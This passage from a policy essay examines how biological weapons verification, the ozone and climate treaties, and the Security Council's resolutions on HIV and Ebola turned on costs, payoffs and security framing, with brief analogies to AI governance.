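Even so, the convention has been of some use. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of Richard Guthrie's reports from the meetings in Geneva, points out that biological weapons never became as common as many commentators had feared, and gives the convention a major share of the credit. How large a share it deserves is uncertain, because many governments probably had the same doubts about the weapons' military value as the Americans did. But a government that was merely curious about the weapons had to break a treaty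 to find out more, and it could not frighten its neighbours by admitting that it had them.

### The attempt to add inspections

Biological facilities are harder to inspect than nuclear plants. A weapons maker can grow a large stock from a tiny sample and destroy it quickly, and the tanks that produce vaccines can also produce anthrax. Determined inspectors can still succeed, as they did in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN teams found that Iraq had imported far more nutrients for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. In 1995, after four years of denials, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons. But the UN teams had unusually wide powers, which few governments would accept without first losing a war.

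In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol, a supplementary treaty that would have required them to declare relevant facilities, receive routine visits and allow investigations of suspected cheating. By early 2001 the chairman had a complete draft. In July the United States rejected it and said further changes could not save it. American officials argued that the visits would put military research and companies' trade secrets at risk without catching a careful cheat. Wasil and colleagues also cite the concern over proprietary information. Other governments suspected that the United States wanted to hide its own defensive research. That September, newspapers revealed that some of this research was secret and came close to what the convention forbids.

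The American objection had some merit, because weak inspections could have made cheating states look compliant. But inspections would also have forced those states to hide more and lie more often, which raises d at least a little. The United States proposed no binding alternative, and in December 2001 it asked to end the negotiating group's mandate.

Members held no talks on verification for the next two decades. In 2022 their five-yearly review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its seven subjects include compliance and verification, scientific advances, and aid for peaceful biology, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

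CBW Events (2025) reported that the members had agreed on only about half of the draft report by December 2025. By the end of the August 2026 session, they had agreed on 93.5%, including passages they had accepted only informally. But all of this agreement is provisional, and a government that dislikes the final package can withdraw its consent to any part.

The remaining disputes are old. Poorer countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while exporters want to keep the right to refuse a sale. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the plan in recent sessions. The United States questioned whether verification measures should be described as legally binding. That position is awkward because, according to *The Invisible Inspectors* in the personal newsletter Malone News, the US president had promised at the UN in September 2025 to pioneer a system that would use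 AI to verify the convention.

Even successful negotiations would not create inspectors, since the verification paragraphs under discussion mainly list what a further working group might discuss. For now the convention has 189 parties but no independent inspection body, as Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. Members are supposed to exchange information each year about laboratories and vaccine plants, but nobody checks it. CBW Events reported that a record 117 members had submitted information by December 2025, still only about three in five.

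Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, who chaired the working group, opened the August session by warning that researchers had used AI to design viruses unknown in nature. A shared sense of danger did not make the negotiations much easier. On the first day, delegates refused to confirm several passages they had already accepted in private, and Meyer ended the meeting early so they could consider whether they wanted to be serious.

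The last session was due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Session Program* (2026), ahead of a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic, but warned that without agreement the whole process could collapse and return to where it stood in 2021. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that some delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better, and Guthrie considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. The Protocol bans only the use of biological weapons, so it could support an investigation after an attack but would provide no grounds for inspecting laboratories beforehand.

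## Ozone and climate change

Nixon could give up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union because the United States lost little by doing so. In the 1980s, American officials found that the country would also lose little by giving up the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 and is probably the most successful environmental treaty so far. Speakers have described climate change in more alarming terms, including at the UN Security Council, but global greenhouse gas emissions have mostly kept rising.

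### From spray cans to the ozone hole

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, drift up to this layer and damage it. Sunlight at that height breaks CFCs apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions don't use it up.

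The United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use. After the press reported that CFCs damaged the ozone layer, Americans cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half (Sunstein 2007, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*). In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in all but essential sprays. The ban had little effect on consumers because few of them depended on sprays. The harm from CFCs was also easy to picture.

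European governments were unconvinced. Britain exported CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. In 1983 the United States, which had already banned CFCs in sprays, proposed that other countries do the same, at no new cost to itself. In 1985 American negotiators also warned that ozone levels might suddenly collapse, which European officials called scaremongering.

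New evidence weakened the doubts. In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957, and by 1987 the "hole" was as large as the United States. A 1986 review by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses. In September 1987, delegates from more than 60 countries met in Montreal. The Americans wanted to cut CFCs by 95% and the Europeans wanted to freeze them, so they settled on a 50% cut by 1998.

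### What the cuts were worth to the United States

President Reagan's officials had disagreed about the treaty. The EPA wanted deep cuts, while the White House budget office was sceptical. According to a participant whom Sunstein quotes, a major breakthrough came when the president's Council of Economic Advisers found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls. The EPA projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 with a 50% cut.

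Sunstein compares the EPA's figures with estimates for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that required rich countries to limit greenhouse gases. He compiled the Kyoto figures from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| Costs and benefits to the United States, in billions of dollars | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1985 dollars) | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
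| The same CFC cuts, made alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol (1990 dollars) | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| The same greenhouse gas cuts, made alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

On these figures, cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did so. Even if the EPA had overstated the benefits of acting alone by a factor of sixty, the cuts would still have paid for themselves. Restraint was the better choice whatever other countries did, so the United States didn't face a prisoner's dilemma and didn't need to trust them to make cuts too.

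The United States still had good reason to want a treaty. Other countries' cuts would add about $2.2 trillion in benefits at no extra American cost. Acting alone would also have done little in the long run to protect the ozone layer, which the EPA expected to shrink by 50% by 2100 without controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% under the treaty.

The benefits look so large partly because the EPA counted harm far into the future and gave it considerable weight. Economists usually discount future benefits, and small differences in the rate matter a lot over a century. At 2% a year, a dollar of benefit a hundred years from now is worth 14 cents today, but at 5% it is worth less than one cent. Sunstein accepts that the EPA's low rate implied some altruism towards future generations, but points out that those generations were American.

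Magraw's reply to Sunstein, *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008), disputes the use of cost-benefit analysis and Sunstein's account of what motivates the United States. According to the editors' summary of the exchange, Magraw considers such analysis unreliable and thinks the comparison plays down important differences between ozone depletion and climate change. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a comment on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, adds that national totals of costs and benefits don't always determine policy, because a small industry that stands to lose heavily may lobby harder than millions of people who would each gain a little. Sunstein claims only that a rough sense of the costs and benefits influenced senators, not that they consulted the tables.

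### Substitutes, trade rules and a fund

American CFC producers had fought controls for a decade when DuPont, the world's largest producer, came out in favour of an international limit in 1986. Its reasons remain unclear, but CFCs were not very profitable, the company cared about its reputation, and it had made progress on substitutes. A treaty would create a world market for those substitutes and stop competitors from making CFCs in countries without controls. European officials suspected that American firms had developed the substitutes in secret. ICI later made a similar calculation, and by 1990 the European Community was pressing for a complete phase-out.

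Poorer countries had less to gain from protecting the ozone layer. Skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin, and India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced more than 90% of its CFCs. The negotiators let developing countries increase their CFC use up to a set level for ten years before making cuts. Richer countries also agreed to pay into a fund, initially worth $400 million by Sunstein's account, to help developing countries switch from CFCs. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after governments had agreed on the fund.

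The protocol also restricts trade in CFCs, and in some products that contain them, with countries that stay outside it. An example with invented numbers shows why such a rule can be powerful. Suppose a country gains 3 by staying out and continuing to make CFCs, but would lose 10 if nobody would trade with it. If the treaty's members account for a share m of its trade, it loses 10m by staying out, so it does better outside only while m is below 0.3. Each country that joins raises m for the rest, so membership can grow quickly after a slow start. If members of the fund also pay the country 2 for joining, the threshold falls to 0.1.

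Nearly every country has since joined the treaty, and members have tightened it repeatedly. By the time Sunstein wrote, global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%, and scientists expected ozone to return to its natural level around 2068. This is the clearest case so far of binding rules accompanied by a change in behavior.

### How much did talk of global danger add?

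Reagan welcomed the Montreal Protocol as a milestone for "all peoples of the world", but he said this in 1988, after his officials had weighed the costs and the Senate had approved it unanimously. Governments had negotiated the treaty through their environmental agencies and diplomats, without any finding by the Security Council.

In 1985, an American warning described ozone loss as a catastrophe for the whole world, and the governments it was meant to persuade dismissed it. This was the closest thing to a test of alarming language. Those governments acted after scientists had measured the ozone hole and industry had begun to develop alternatives to the chemicals that caused it. The evidence and the alternatives both changed what governments expected to gain and lose.

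Public fear in the United States reduced aerosol sales before there was any law, and it probably helped to produce the Senate's 80 to 2 vote in 1987 for drastic cuts. But Americans feared skin cancer, which is closer to a public health frame than to a global security one. The image of a hole in the earth's protective shield had a wider appeal. According to a study that Sunstein cites, the discovery of the hole transformed the politics of the talks, though nobody can say how much of that effect came from the image and how much from the data behind it.

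The language of global danger may have sped up policy more than it changed its direction. The United States had enough reason to make cuts on its own, but many other governments were apparently willing to cut deeply only if others did too. Their choice resembled an assurance game, in which a shared account of the danger can make each government more confident that the others will act. Sunstein credits the negotiations with spreading information to governments that might otherwise have neglected the problem.

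### Climate change reaches the Security Council

In June 1988, nine months after the Montreal Protocol, scientists and officials met in Toronto for a conference on the changing atmosphere and "global security". Their closing statement compared the possible consequences of humanity's experiment with the atmosphere to those of a nuclear war. That December, the UN General Assembly called climate change a "common concern of mankind".

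Four years later governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which set the goal of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. It contained no binding limits on emissions because the United States refused to accept any. Uchaev and Kvartalnov count the negotiations of 1987–1992 as a failed attempt at macrosecuritization, and argue that officials came to treat climate change as something humanity could live with indefinitely. Another, simpler explanation for the American refusal is the expected cost of limiting emissions.

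Britain brought climate change to the Security Council in April 2007. Many developing countries, including China, objected that the Council was the wrong place for it. In July 2011, under Germany's presidency, the Council agreed on a statement expressing concern that climate change might in the long run aggravate existing threats to peace. The statement created no duties and confirmed that the UNFCCC was the main instrument for dealing with climate change.

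Over the following years, the Council mentioned the effects of warming in resolutions about particular places, including Iraq and several African countries. PBS's *Russia vetoes U.N. resolution linking climate change to international security* (2021) describes the December 2021 draft resolution as the first devoted to climate-related security. Ireland and Niger proposed it, and 113 of the UN's 193 members co-sponsored it.

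The draft would have asked the UN Secretary-General to make climate risks a central part of the UN's conflict prevention strategies, but it would not have required any country to cut its emissions. A peacekeeping mission, for example, might have had to consider how drought was driving herders onto farmers' land. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, judged that the draft's main purpose was symbolic. It was meant to give climate risks a permanent place on the Council's agenda, as an earlier resolution had done for women's role in peace and security.

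On 13 December, twelve members voted for the draft, Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. Russia's vote was a veto, so the draft failed.

### Why Russia, India and China objected

According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* (2021), Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the resolution would divert attention from the real causes of conflict in the countries concerned. He also feared it would give the Council a pretext to intervene in any country's internal affairs, according to the environmental site Earth.Org's article *Russia vetoes UN resolution on how climate change is a threat*.

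India's T. S. Tirumurti said rich countries were trying to avoid their responsibilities in the proper forum, the UNFCCC. He argued that they had provided far less money than they had promised and now wanted to move the issue to a body that did not decide by consensus or reflect the interests of developing countries. He said developing countries needed a trillion dollars.

China's Zhang Jun warned against the "securitization of climate issues". He accepted that climate change could affect peace, but he called the connection complex and preferred that the Council deal with it country by country. He thought the most important step was to cut emissions, which the draft did nothing about. He too thought the draft might give rich countries an excuse to neglect their historical responsibility.

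Another explanation, at least for Russia, is economic interest. IMCCS's *Is it Time to "Climatize" the UN Security Council?* (2021), from a network of military and security experts, points out that Russia's economy depends on oil and gas. But a text about conflict prevention posed little threat to Russia's fuel exports. NUPI's *Russia's 'nyet' does not mean climate security is off the Security Council agenda* (2021) notes that in the same month, Russia accepted a decision on climate cooperation in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a body that cannot impose sanctions or authorize force. This suggests that Russia also objected to the Council's powers, or to how the Council might use them later.

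Some supporters also had doubts. Kenya voted for the draft but did not co-sponsor it, and its ambassador said some of the draft's strongest supporters had helped weaken commitments at the Glasgow climate summit a month earlier. France had worried that a Russian veto would set the subject back, according to Crisis Group, a non-profit that studies armed conflict. Niger's ambassador asked why the Council could adopt a resolution on COVID-19 but not on climate change.

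The objections from India and China resemble Hobson and Corry's warning about who gets to speak for humanity. Both governments accepted that the danger was real and shared, but they objected to letting the Security Council's five permanent members, three of them Western, decide how to respond. Framing the danger as a global security issue made them more suspicious in this case, because it came with a proposal to shift authority to a body they did not trust or, in India's case, had no permanent seat on.

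### The Paris Agreement and the American exits

Governments had already reached their main climate agreement under the UNFCCC. In Paris in December 2015, almost 200 countries agreed to hold warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. Each country sets its own target and submits a new one every five years. It must report on its progress but faces no penalty for missing the target. Governments give up very little sovereignty under these terms, which helps to explain why so many could accept them.

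The great powers reached some consensus first. China and the United States, the two largest emitters, announced their climate targets together in November 2014. Their leaders called climate change a grave threat to humanity, but each country had chosen a target it expected to meet through policies it could defend at home.

American support for that consensus has not lasted. President Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in his first term, and President Biden rejoined in February 2021, promising to cut emissions by 50 to 52%. Trump ordered a second withdrawal when he returned to office. *So long, Paris* (Schonhardt, 2026) reports that it took effect on 27 January 2026, making the United States the only country to have left twice.

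Trump also decided to leave the UNFCCC. The withdrawal is dated 27 February 2026 and will take effect a year later, according to the UN's depositary notice, *United States of America* (2026). In 2021, the American ambassador had defended the draft at the Security Council and said Russia could not stop the global movement on climate. In May 2026, the United States and Russia both voted against a General Assembly resolution supporting a World Court opinion on countries' duty to protect the climate, according to Ada Derana's *UN votes to support strong action on climate change* (2026). The resolution passed by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, and is not binding.

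The United States sent no delegation to the annual climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. The conference ended without a final agreement because European and vulnerable countries rejected a text that left out fossil fuels. Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action* (2026) calls this the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009.

The Paris Agreement is still in force. CBS News' *U.N. COP31 climate conference ends with no agreement* (2026) reports that the draft text in Antalya put expected warming at just over 2.5 °C if governments fully carry out their current plans, compared with more than 4 °C in projections made before Paris. The agreement did not cause the whole difference, since solar and wind power became much cheaper over the same period, and governments have often missed their own targets.

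### What security language has done for climate policy

Researchers have found the clearest effects of framing climate change as a security threat in areas other than emissions, although its supporters hope mainly to cut emissions. Boulton (2022), in *PLAN E*, reviews the literature and describes the military's role as limited to advising on the effects of climate change and helping after disasters. Joshua Busby, one of the scholars she cites, found a patchwork of measures, such as a UN mechanism that brings climate risks into general planning. Lisa Dellmuth and colleagues found little evidence that international organizations had securitized climate change coherently. They report a debate over whether securitization had failed or the reverse had happened, with climate concerns entering defence, migration and development policy.

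A defence ministry can raise a sea wall around a naval base, but it has no authority over emissions from power stations, farms or cars. Officials who ask how climate change will affect the armed forces will therefore tend to recommend adaptation. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, followed this pattern in a September 2026 speech that called climate change an urgent national security issue. The first consequences he drew were better risk assessment and better management of shocks, according to the published text, FCDO's *What climate security means now* (2026). In November Britain appointed a climate security envoy, according to ABC News' *UK names a climate security envoy* (2026). These outcomes are at the levels of attention and institutions.

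Energy is an exception, because a country can reduce its dependence on foreign fuel and its emissions at the same time. Miliband argued that the wars in Ukraine and Iran had shown the value of clean energy for national independence. This would be positive linkage, since other countries benefit from the lower emissions. But fear of depending on foreign fuel can also lead governments to favour domestic coal or new gas contracts. Hindustan Times reports that in 2026 many governments put energy security ahead of the move away from fossil fuels.

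Critics think security language does harm. Daniel Deudney argued in 1990 that environmental damage differs so much from a military threat that traditional security thinking would be ineffective or worse. There is no enemy to deter, and armed forces are organized for competition between states. *A Well-Intentioned Curse?*, a student essay on this debate, cites studies in which treating fisheries or rivers as security matters made governments more protective of their own share. One links China's approach to water with militarization and competition with India. A government that sees climate migrants as a threat might likewise spend on border guards instead of helping people stay where they live.

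These studies show that the risk is plausible, but the causal evidence is thin. China and India had a border dispute long before either worried about climate change, so their rivalry may have caused the security language rather than resulted from it. The essay also credits securitization with contributing to climate treaties as early as the 1990s, but the Security Council's debates came too late to influence those early treaties.

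The case for security language is that it reaches people who ignore environmentalists. In December 2017, six months after announcing his first withdrawal from Paris, Trump signed a defence law that called climate change a direct threat to American national security and required the Pentagon to list its most vulnerable bases. A Republican Congress had passed the law, though a bill to limit emissions would have had no chance there. Security language therefore kept some climate work going under a government that rejected most climate policy.

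That protection was limited and did not last. The law dealt with flooded runways and storm damage and did nothing about emissions. In 2025 Trump's new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said his department no longer did climate work. McKenzie's (2017) thesis, *The Ultimate Collective Problem: Why National Security Can't Solve Global Climate Change*, asks whether invoking security could ever make climate policy important enough that the energy industry and other opponents could no longer block it.

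Boulton draws the opposite lesson from the weak results. She argues that governments have never put climate change at the centre of their security strategy, and that keeping it a minor concern is now the greater risk. To limit the danger of militarization, she proposes treating harmful activities, rather than any group of people, as the threat. Her claim is hard to test because no great power has tried such a strategy. The strategy would also have to overcome the opposition that has blocked ordinary climate policy.

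Alarm can also make later warnings less credible. According to 24 Chasa's *ООН: Изменението на климата е реалност* (2026), Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the people now warning about AI had also predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Some activists and politicians had used 12 years as a deadline for survival, but climate scientists had made no such prediction.

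### Payoffs against frames

The two treaties favour an explanation based on costs and payoffs. The United States led on ozone but resisted binding limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain and much of Europe did the reverse. All of them could have described either problem as a danger to the whole world, but their positions followed the expected costs more closely. Sunstein argues that even Kyoto's supporters had often chosen targets that cost them little, and Russia and other eastern European countries stood to earn billions by selling permits they did not need.

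The Kyoto figures also show why greater alarm might not have changed the American position. If framing had convinced American officials that climate change was ten times as harmful as the economists thought, and the treaty's benefits had risen in proportion, those benefits would have grown from 12 to 120 billion dollars, still far below the cost of 325 billion. The benefit of acting alone would have remained zero. Nordhaus and Boyer expected Kyoto to reduce warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100, mainly because it placed no limits on China, India and other developing countries. Framing can make a danger seem more harmful, but governments also need a remedy that would prevent much of the harm.

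But perceived costs and benefits can depend on frames and on who promotes them. An early analysis in the Clinton administration estimated that Kyoto would raise the average family's energy bill by 70 to 110 dollars a year. An industry-funded study put the average cost at 2,700 dollars per household a year. Sunstein considers that figure wildly inflated but says it received much publicity. George W. Bush used the economic frame, rejecting the treaty because of the harm to the American economy. Later work, such as the British government's Stern Review of 2006, put the damage from climate change much higher than Nordhaus and Boyer had.

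The comparison also can't isolate the effect of framing, because the two problems differ in many other ways. A small number of companies made CFCs and could sell replacements. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and the firms and countries that produced them had no equally profitable substitute. Ozone loss threatened voters in the most influential countries with skin cancer, a familiar disease, whereas early estimates suggested that climate change would do its worst damage elsewhere. Climate change would have been much harder to solve even if governments had described it exactly as they described ozone loss.

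Proposals for AI differ in the same ways. Screening orders for synthetic DNA resembles the ban on CFCs in spray cans, because it is worth doing even if other countries don't. A limit on training the most capable models is closer to the Kyoto Protocol, since it could be costly and would achieve little if a major developer did not take part. Safety techniques that let companies keep most of a model's commercial value would resemble DuPont's substitutes for CFCs, and could make restraint acceptable to governments that declarations had not persuaded.

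## HIV, Ebola and COVID-19 at the UN Security Council

Before Russia vetoed the climate resolution in 2021, the Security Council had adopted resolutions on HIV, Ebola and COVID-19. These are the closest precedents for formally declaring that AI endangers everyone, because viruses also cross borders without military force. All three resolutions passed unanimously, but *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19* (Pavone, 2021) shows that the Council described the danger differently each time. It used the phrase "threat to international peace and security" only for Ebola, and that phrase opens the way to binding measures.

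| | HIV | Ebola | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 1308, 17 July 2000 | 2177, 18 September 2014 | 2532, 1 July 2020 |
| Wording | "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security" | "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" |
| Main backers | United States | United States, with at least 130 co-sponsors | France and Tunisia |
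| Vote | 15–0 | 15–0 | 15–0 |
| Main request | HIV training and voluntary testing for peacekeepers | Medical aid and an end to travel bans | A 90-day pause in armed conflicts |

### HIV and the peacekeepers

In January 2000 the United States held the Council's rotating presidency, and Vice President Al Gore chaired its first meeting on a disease. American officials argued that AIDS was killing so many soldiers, teachers and civil servants in Africa that whole states might fail. Another concern was that peacekeepers would catch or spread the virus. The Council adopted Resolution 1308 six months later. American diplomats had promoted it, although the UN Security Council (2000) record of the meeting describes the draft as the result of consultations among members.

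The UN Security Council made modest requests in *Resolution 1308 (2000)*, most of which deals with the training, testing and treatment of peacekeeping personnel. The Council expressed "keen interest" in further discussion of access to treatment for everyone else, but it asked no government for money.

In 2001 the UN's peacekeeping department agreed to work with UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, and it later sent AIDS advisers to its larger missions. This was probably due largely to the resolution, which had called for something very similar. But supporters of the security frame often have a larger effect in mind, the growth of spending on AIDS.

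### Where the money for AIDS came from

UNAIDS's *Financing the response to AIDS* (2006) estimates that yearly AIDS funding in low- and middle-income countries rose from $300 million in 1996 to $8.3 billion in 2005. The estimate includes what patients and their families paid themselves.

| Year | Funding, in billions of dollars | Events since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 0.3 | UNAIDS begins work |
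| 2000 | 1.4 | Resolution 1308 |
| 2001 | 1.6 | Price of generic AIDS drugs collapses |
| 2003 | just under 5 | Global Fund founded, PEPFAR announced |
| 2005 | 8.3 | PEPFAR begins paying for treatment |
| 2008 | 13.7 | |

Two new institutions handled much of the money. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pools contributions from governments and private donors, opened in January 2002. A year later President George W. Bush announced the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) and promised $15 billion over five years. According to GreenFacts, PEPFAR paid out $570 million in 15 countries in 2004.

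HIV funding grew by about 47% a year from 1996 to 2000 and about 43% a year from 2000 to 2005. If the earlier rate had continued, funding in 2005 would have been about $9.6 billion, more than the actual total. This comparison slightly understates any effect of the resolution, because fast percentage growth is easier from a small base. In dollars, the average yearly increase was five times larger after 2000. But funding barely changed in the first year after the resolution and then tripled in two years, so whatever drove the increase probably happened between 2001 and 2003.

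The fall in drug prices is a plausible explanation for the growth in HIV treatment. In 2000, a year's supply of HIV drugs usually cost more than $10,000 per patient. In February 2001, the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered the same supply to the aid group Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) for $350. UNAIDS reports that 1.3 million people in low- and middle-income countries were on treatment by the end of 2005. Their drugs would have cost $13 billion a year at $10,000 each, well above the total funding available for AIDS, but about $455 million at $350 each. Before the price fell, even a government that fully accepted the security argument had no affordable way to act on it.

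Activists helped bring down the price of HIV drugs. South Africa's Treatment Action Campaign and Médecins Sans Frontières attacked drug companies for defending patents while patients died, and in April 2001 the companies dropped a lawsuit against a South African law that allowed cheaper medicines. The same movement had dominated the international AIDS conference in Durban, which ended three days before the Council adopted Resolution 1308. The resolution's preamble mentions the conference, so the Council was partly responding to a campaign already under way.

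Bush's case for PEPFAR was mainly humanitarian. In his 2003 State of the Union address, he called the plan a work of mercy and noted that the drugs had become far cheaper. Conservative Christians had already taken up the cause. The year before, Senator Jesse Helms, a longstanding opponent of foreign aid, had asked for $500 million to protect babies from infection, citing religious reasons.

The Clinton administration had also called AIDS a threat to national security in 2000, and Bush's 2002 National Security Strategy discussed the disease. These security arguments may well have won over some officials who would have ignored a health ministry. But international spending on malaria rose from less than $100 million in 2000 to about $1.7 billion in 2010, even though the Council never adopted a resolution calling malaria a security risk. The comparison isn't clean, because malaria programs benefited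 from institutions that governments had created largely in response to AIDS. Still, it suggests that aid for disease was growing quickly in those years whether or not a disease was labeled a security risk.

### The debate over securitizing AIDS

In *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?* (2006), the political scientist Stefan Elbe set out the arguments for and against treating AIDS as a security threat. He expected that doing so would attract attention and money, including from leaders who had seen AIDS as a minor health problem. This was a strong argument in favour, because millions of people were dying for lack of drugs.

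His objections concern what governments might do with that attention. Security language could shift the response from health workers and patients' groups to armies and intelligence services, which can override the rights of infected people. An army worried about its readiness might, for example, test every recruit and dismiss those with the virus. Governments might also treat soldiers and officials first because the state depends on them. Donors who gave for the sake of their own security could lose interest in countries that posed no danger to them. And describing AIDS as an overwhelming threat could make the public more afraid of people who carried the virus, a fear campaigners had spent years trying to reduce.

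Elbe concluded that securitization theory could not settle the dilemma, but that speakers who knew of it could at least link AIDS to security in less harmful ways. One option is to change the referent object. Elbe (2006), in *HIV/AIDS*, describes the disease as a danger to "human security", the security of individual people, and counts lack of access to drugs as part of that danger. On that view, the obvious remedy is to treat everyone who needs it.

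Most of the new money paid for civilian programmes, so Elbe's worry that soldiers would come first did not come true on a large scale. In *HIV, AIDS and security*, McInnes and Rushton (2010) offer a reason, arguing that AIDS was "only partially securitized at best" and that people had overestimated both the political agreement behind the idea and the evidence for it. If governments never fully accepted AIDS as a security threat, neither the money nor any abuses can be attributed to the security frame. They also argue that the frame's effects varied from case to case.

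The factual claims also had problems. Barnett and Prins (2006), in *HIV/AIDS and security*, a report for UNAIDS, questioned whether the link between AIDS and security was as well understood as many people said. De Waal (2010), in *Reframing governance, security and conflict in the light of HIV/AIDS*, drew together the results of 29 research projects on the disease's relationship to armies, wars and fragile states. Botswana and Swaziland, which had some of the highest infection rates in the world, did not collapse, though treatment may have helped prevent that. The Council became more cautious. Its second resolution on AIDS, in 2011, described the damage the disease could do to societies but, as Pavone notes, no longer called it a potential threat to peace and security.

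A government that accepts a security claim on weak evidence may still do some good, and millions of people did get treatment in these years. But the claim that AIDS would bring down states gave donors a reason to help that could disappear once the states survived, while the humanitarian reason didn't depend on that prediction.

### Ebola and the strongest declaration

The evidence of danger was much clearer in 2014. In earlier outbreaks, Ebola had killed about two-thirds of the people known to have caught it. It had been spreading in Guinea since December 2013 and had reached Liberia and Sierra Leone. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international health emergency on 8 August, when it knew of about 1,800 cases. By the Council's meeting on 18 September, there were about 5,300 cases and more than 2,600 people had died, as Akst reported in *Ebola Outbreak Threatens World Security*.

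UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told the meeting that cases were doubling every three weeks and that the response had to grow about twentyfold, according to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014). A health worker speaking by video from Monrovia, Liberia's capital, described patients begging at the gates of full clinics. The Council called for field hospitals, medical staff and aircraft, and asked governments to lift travel restrictions that were isolating the three countries. The resolution had a record number of co-sponsors, 130 according to the American ambassador and 134 according to Scrip's *Ebola*.

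The Council had found a threat to peace, but it imposed no sanctions and sent no force. Pavone considers its role legally symbolic but crucial for coordinating the response, raising money and building momentum. He also credits the Obama administration, which worked with China to get the resolution adopted.

It is difficult to say how much the resolution added, because two important decisions came before the vote. President Obama had announced two days earlier that the United States would send up to 3,000 troops to build treatment units and train health workers. Ban announced a new UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER) at the Council meeting, but he had already decided to set it up after the presidents of the three countries asked for help.

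Several governments pledged more help at the meeting. Britain then sent about 750 troops to Sierra Leone, and China sent military medical teams. In December the US Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funds to fight Ebola at home and abroad. By then a traveller from Liberia had died of the disease in Dallas and two of his nurses had caught it, so American politicians had a more immediate reason than a Council resolution to spend money. This was a case of positive linkage, since stopping the epidemic in West Africa also protected Americans.

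Governments were less willing to comply where they saw a risk to themselves. Australia, then a member of the Council, voted for the resolution, which called for lifting general travel restrictions. In late October, Australia stopped issuing visas to people from the affected countries, and Canada did much the same a few days later.

### Whether the help arrived in time

Cases were doubling every three weeks, so delay could do serious harm. The first treatment unit that the American military built for the general population in Liberia opened on 10 November, 53 days after the vote. If cases had kept growing at that rate, they would have risen almost sixfold in that time, offsetting much of the benefit of a response twenty times larger.

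Liberia recorded 300 to 400 new Ebola cases a week in August and September, but the number was falling by October. By then, people had stopped touching the sick and washing the bodies of the dead, communities had isolated suspected cases, and existing burial teams and clinics had expanded. The eleven treatment units that the American military built there treated only 28 Ebola patients. Some of the troops' other work, such as running laboratories and training staff, was more useful, but most of the aid that the Security Council resolution had encouraged governments to send came too late to start the decline in Liberia.

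In Sierra Leone the epidemic peaked later, at more than 500 cases a week in November, and foreign help mattered more. A 2015 modelling study by Adam Kucharski and colleagues, *Measuring the impact of Ebola control measures in Sierra Leone*, estimated that extra treatment beds prevented about 57,000 infections by February 2015, and that opening the same beds a month earlier would have prevented about 12,500 more. These estimates depend on assumptions about how the disease would otherwise have spread, but they show how much a declaration could achieve just by speeding up aid that governments would have sent anyway.

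The missed opportunity came in June, when MSF warned that the Ebola epidemic was out of control. There were then some 600 known cases. WHO didn't declare an emergency until August, and the Council acted six weeks after that. Governments agreed on the strongest wording only when the danger was obvious, which helps to explain why the resolution had a record number of sponsors and why the beds arrived late.

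In 2015, a panel chaired by Barbara Stocking reviewed WHO's response and found that UNMEER had helped to win political and financial support but had been less successful at coordinating work on the ground, partly because it bypassed existing arrangements. The panel advised against creating a full UN mission in future health emergencies. UNMEER closed in July 2015, and the epidemic ended in 2016 after killing more than 11,300 people.

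### COVID-19 and a divided Council

The Security Council adopted its first resolution on COVID-19 on 1 July 2020, almost four months after WHO called the disease a pandemic on 11 March. Between those dates, WHO's count of cases rose from about 118,000 to more than 10 million.

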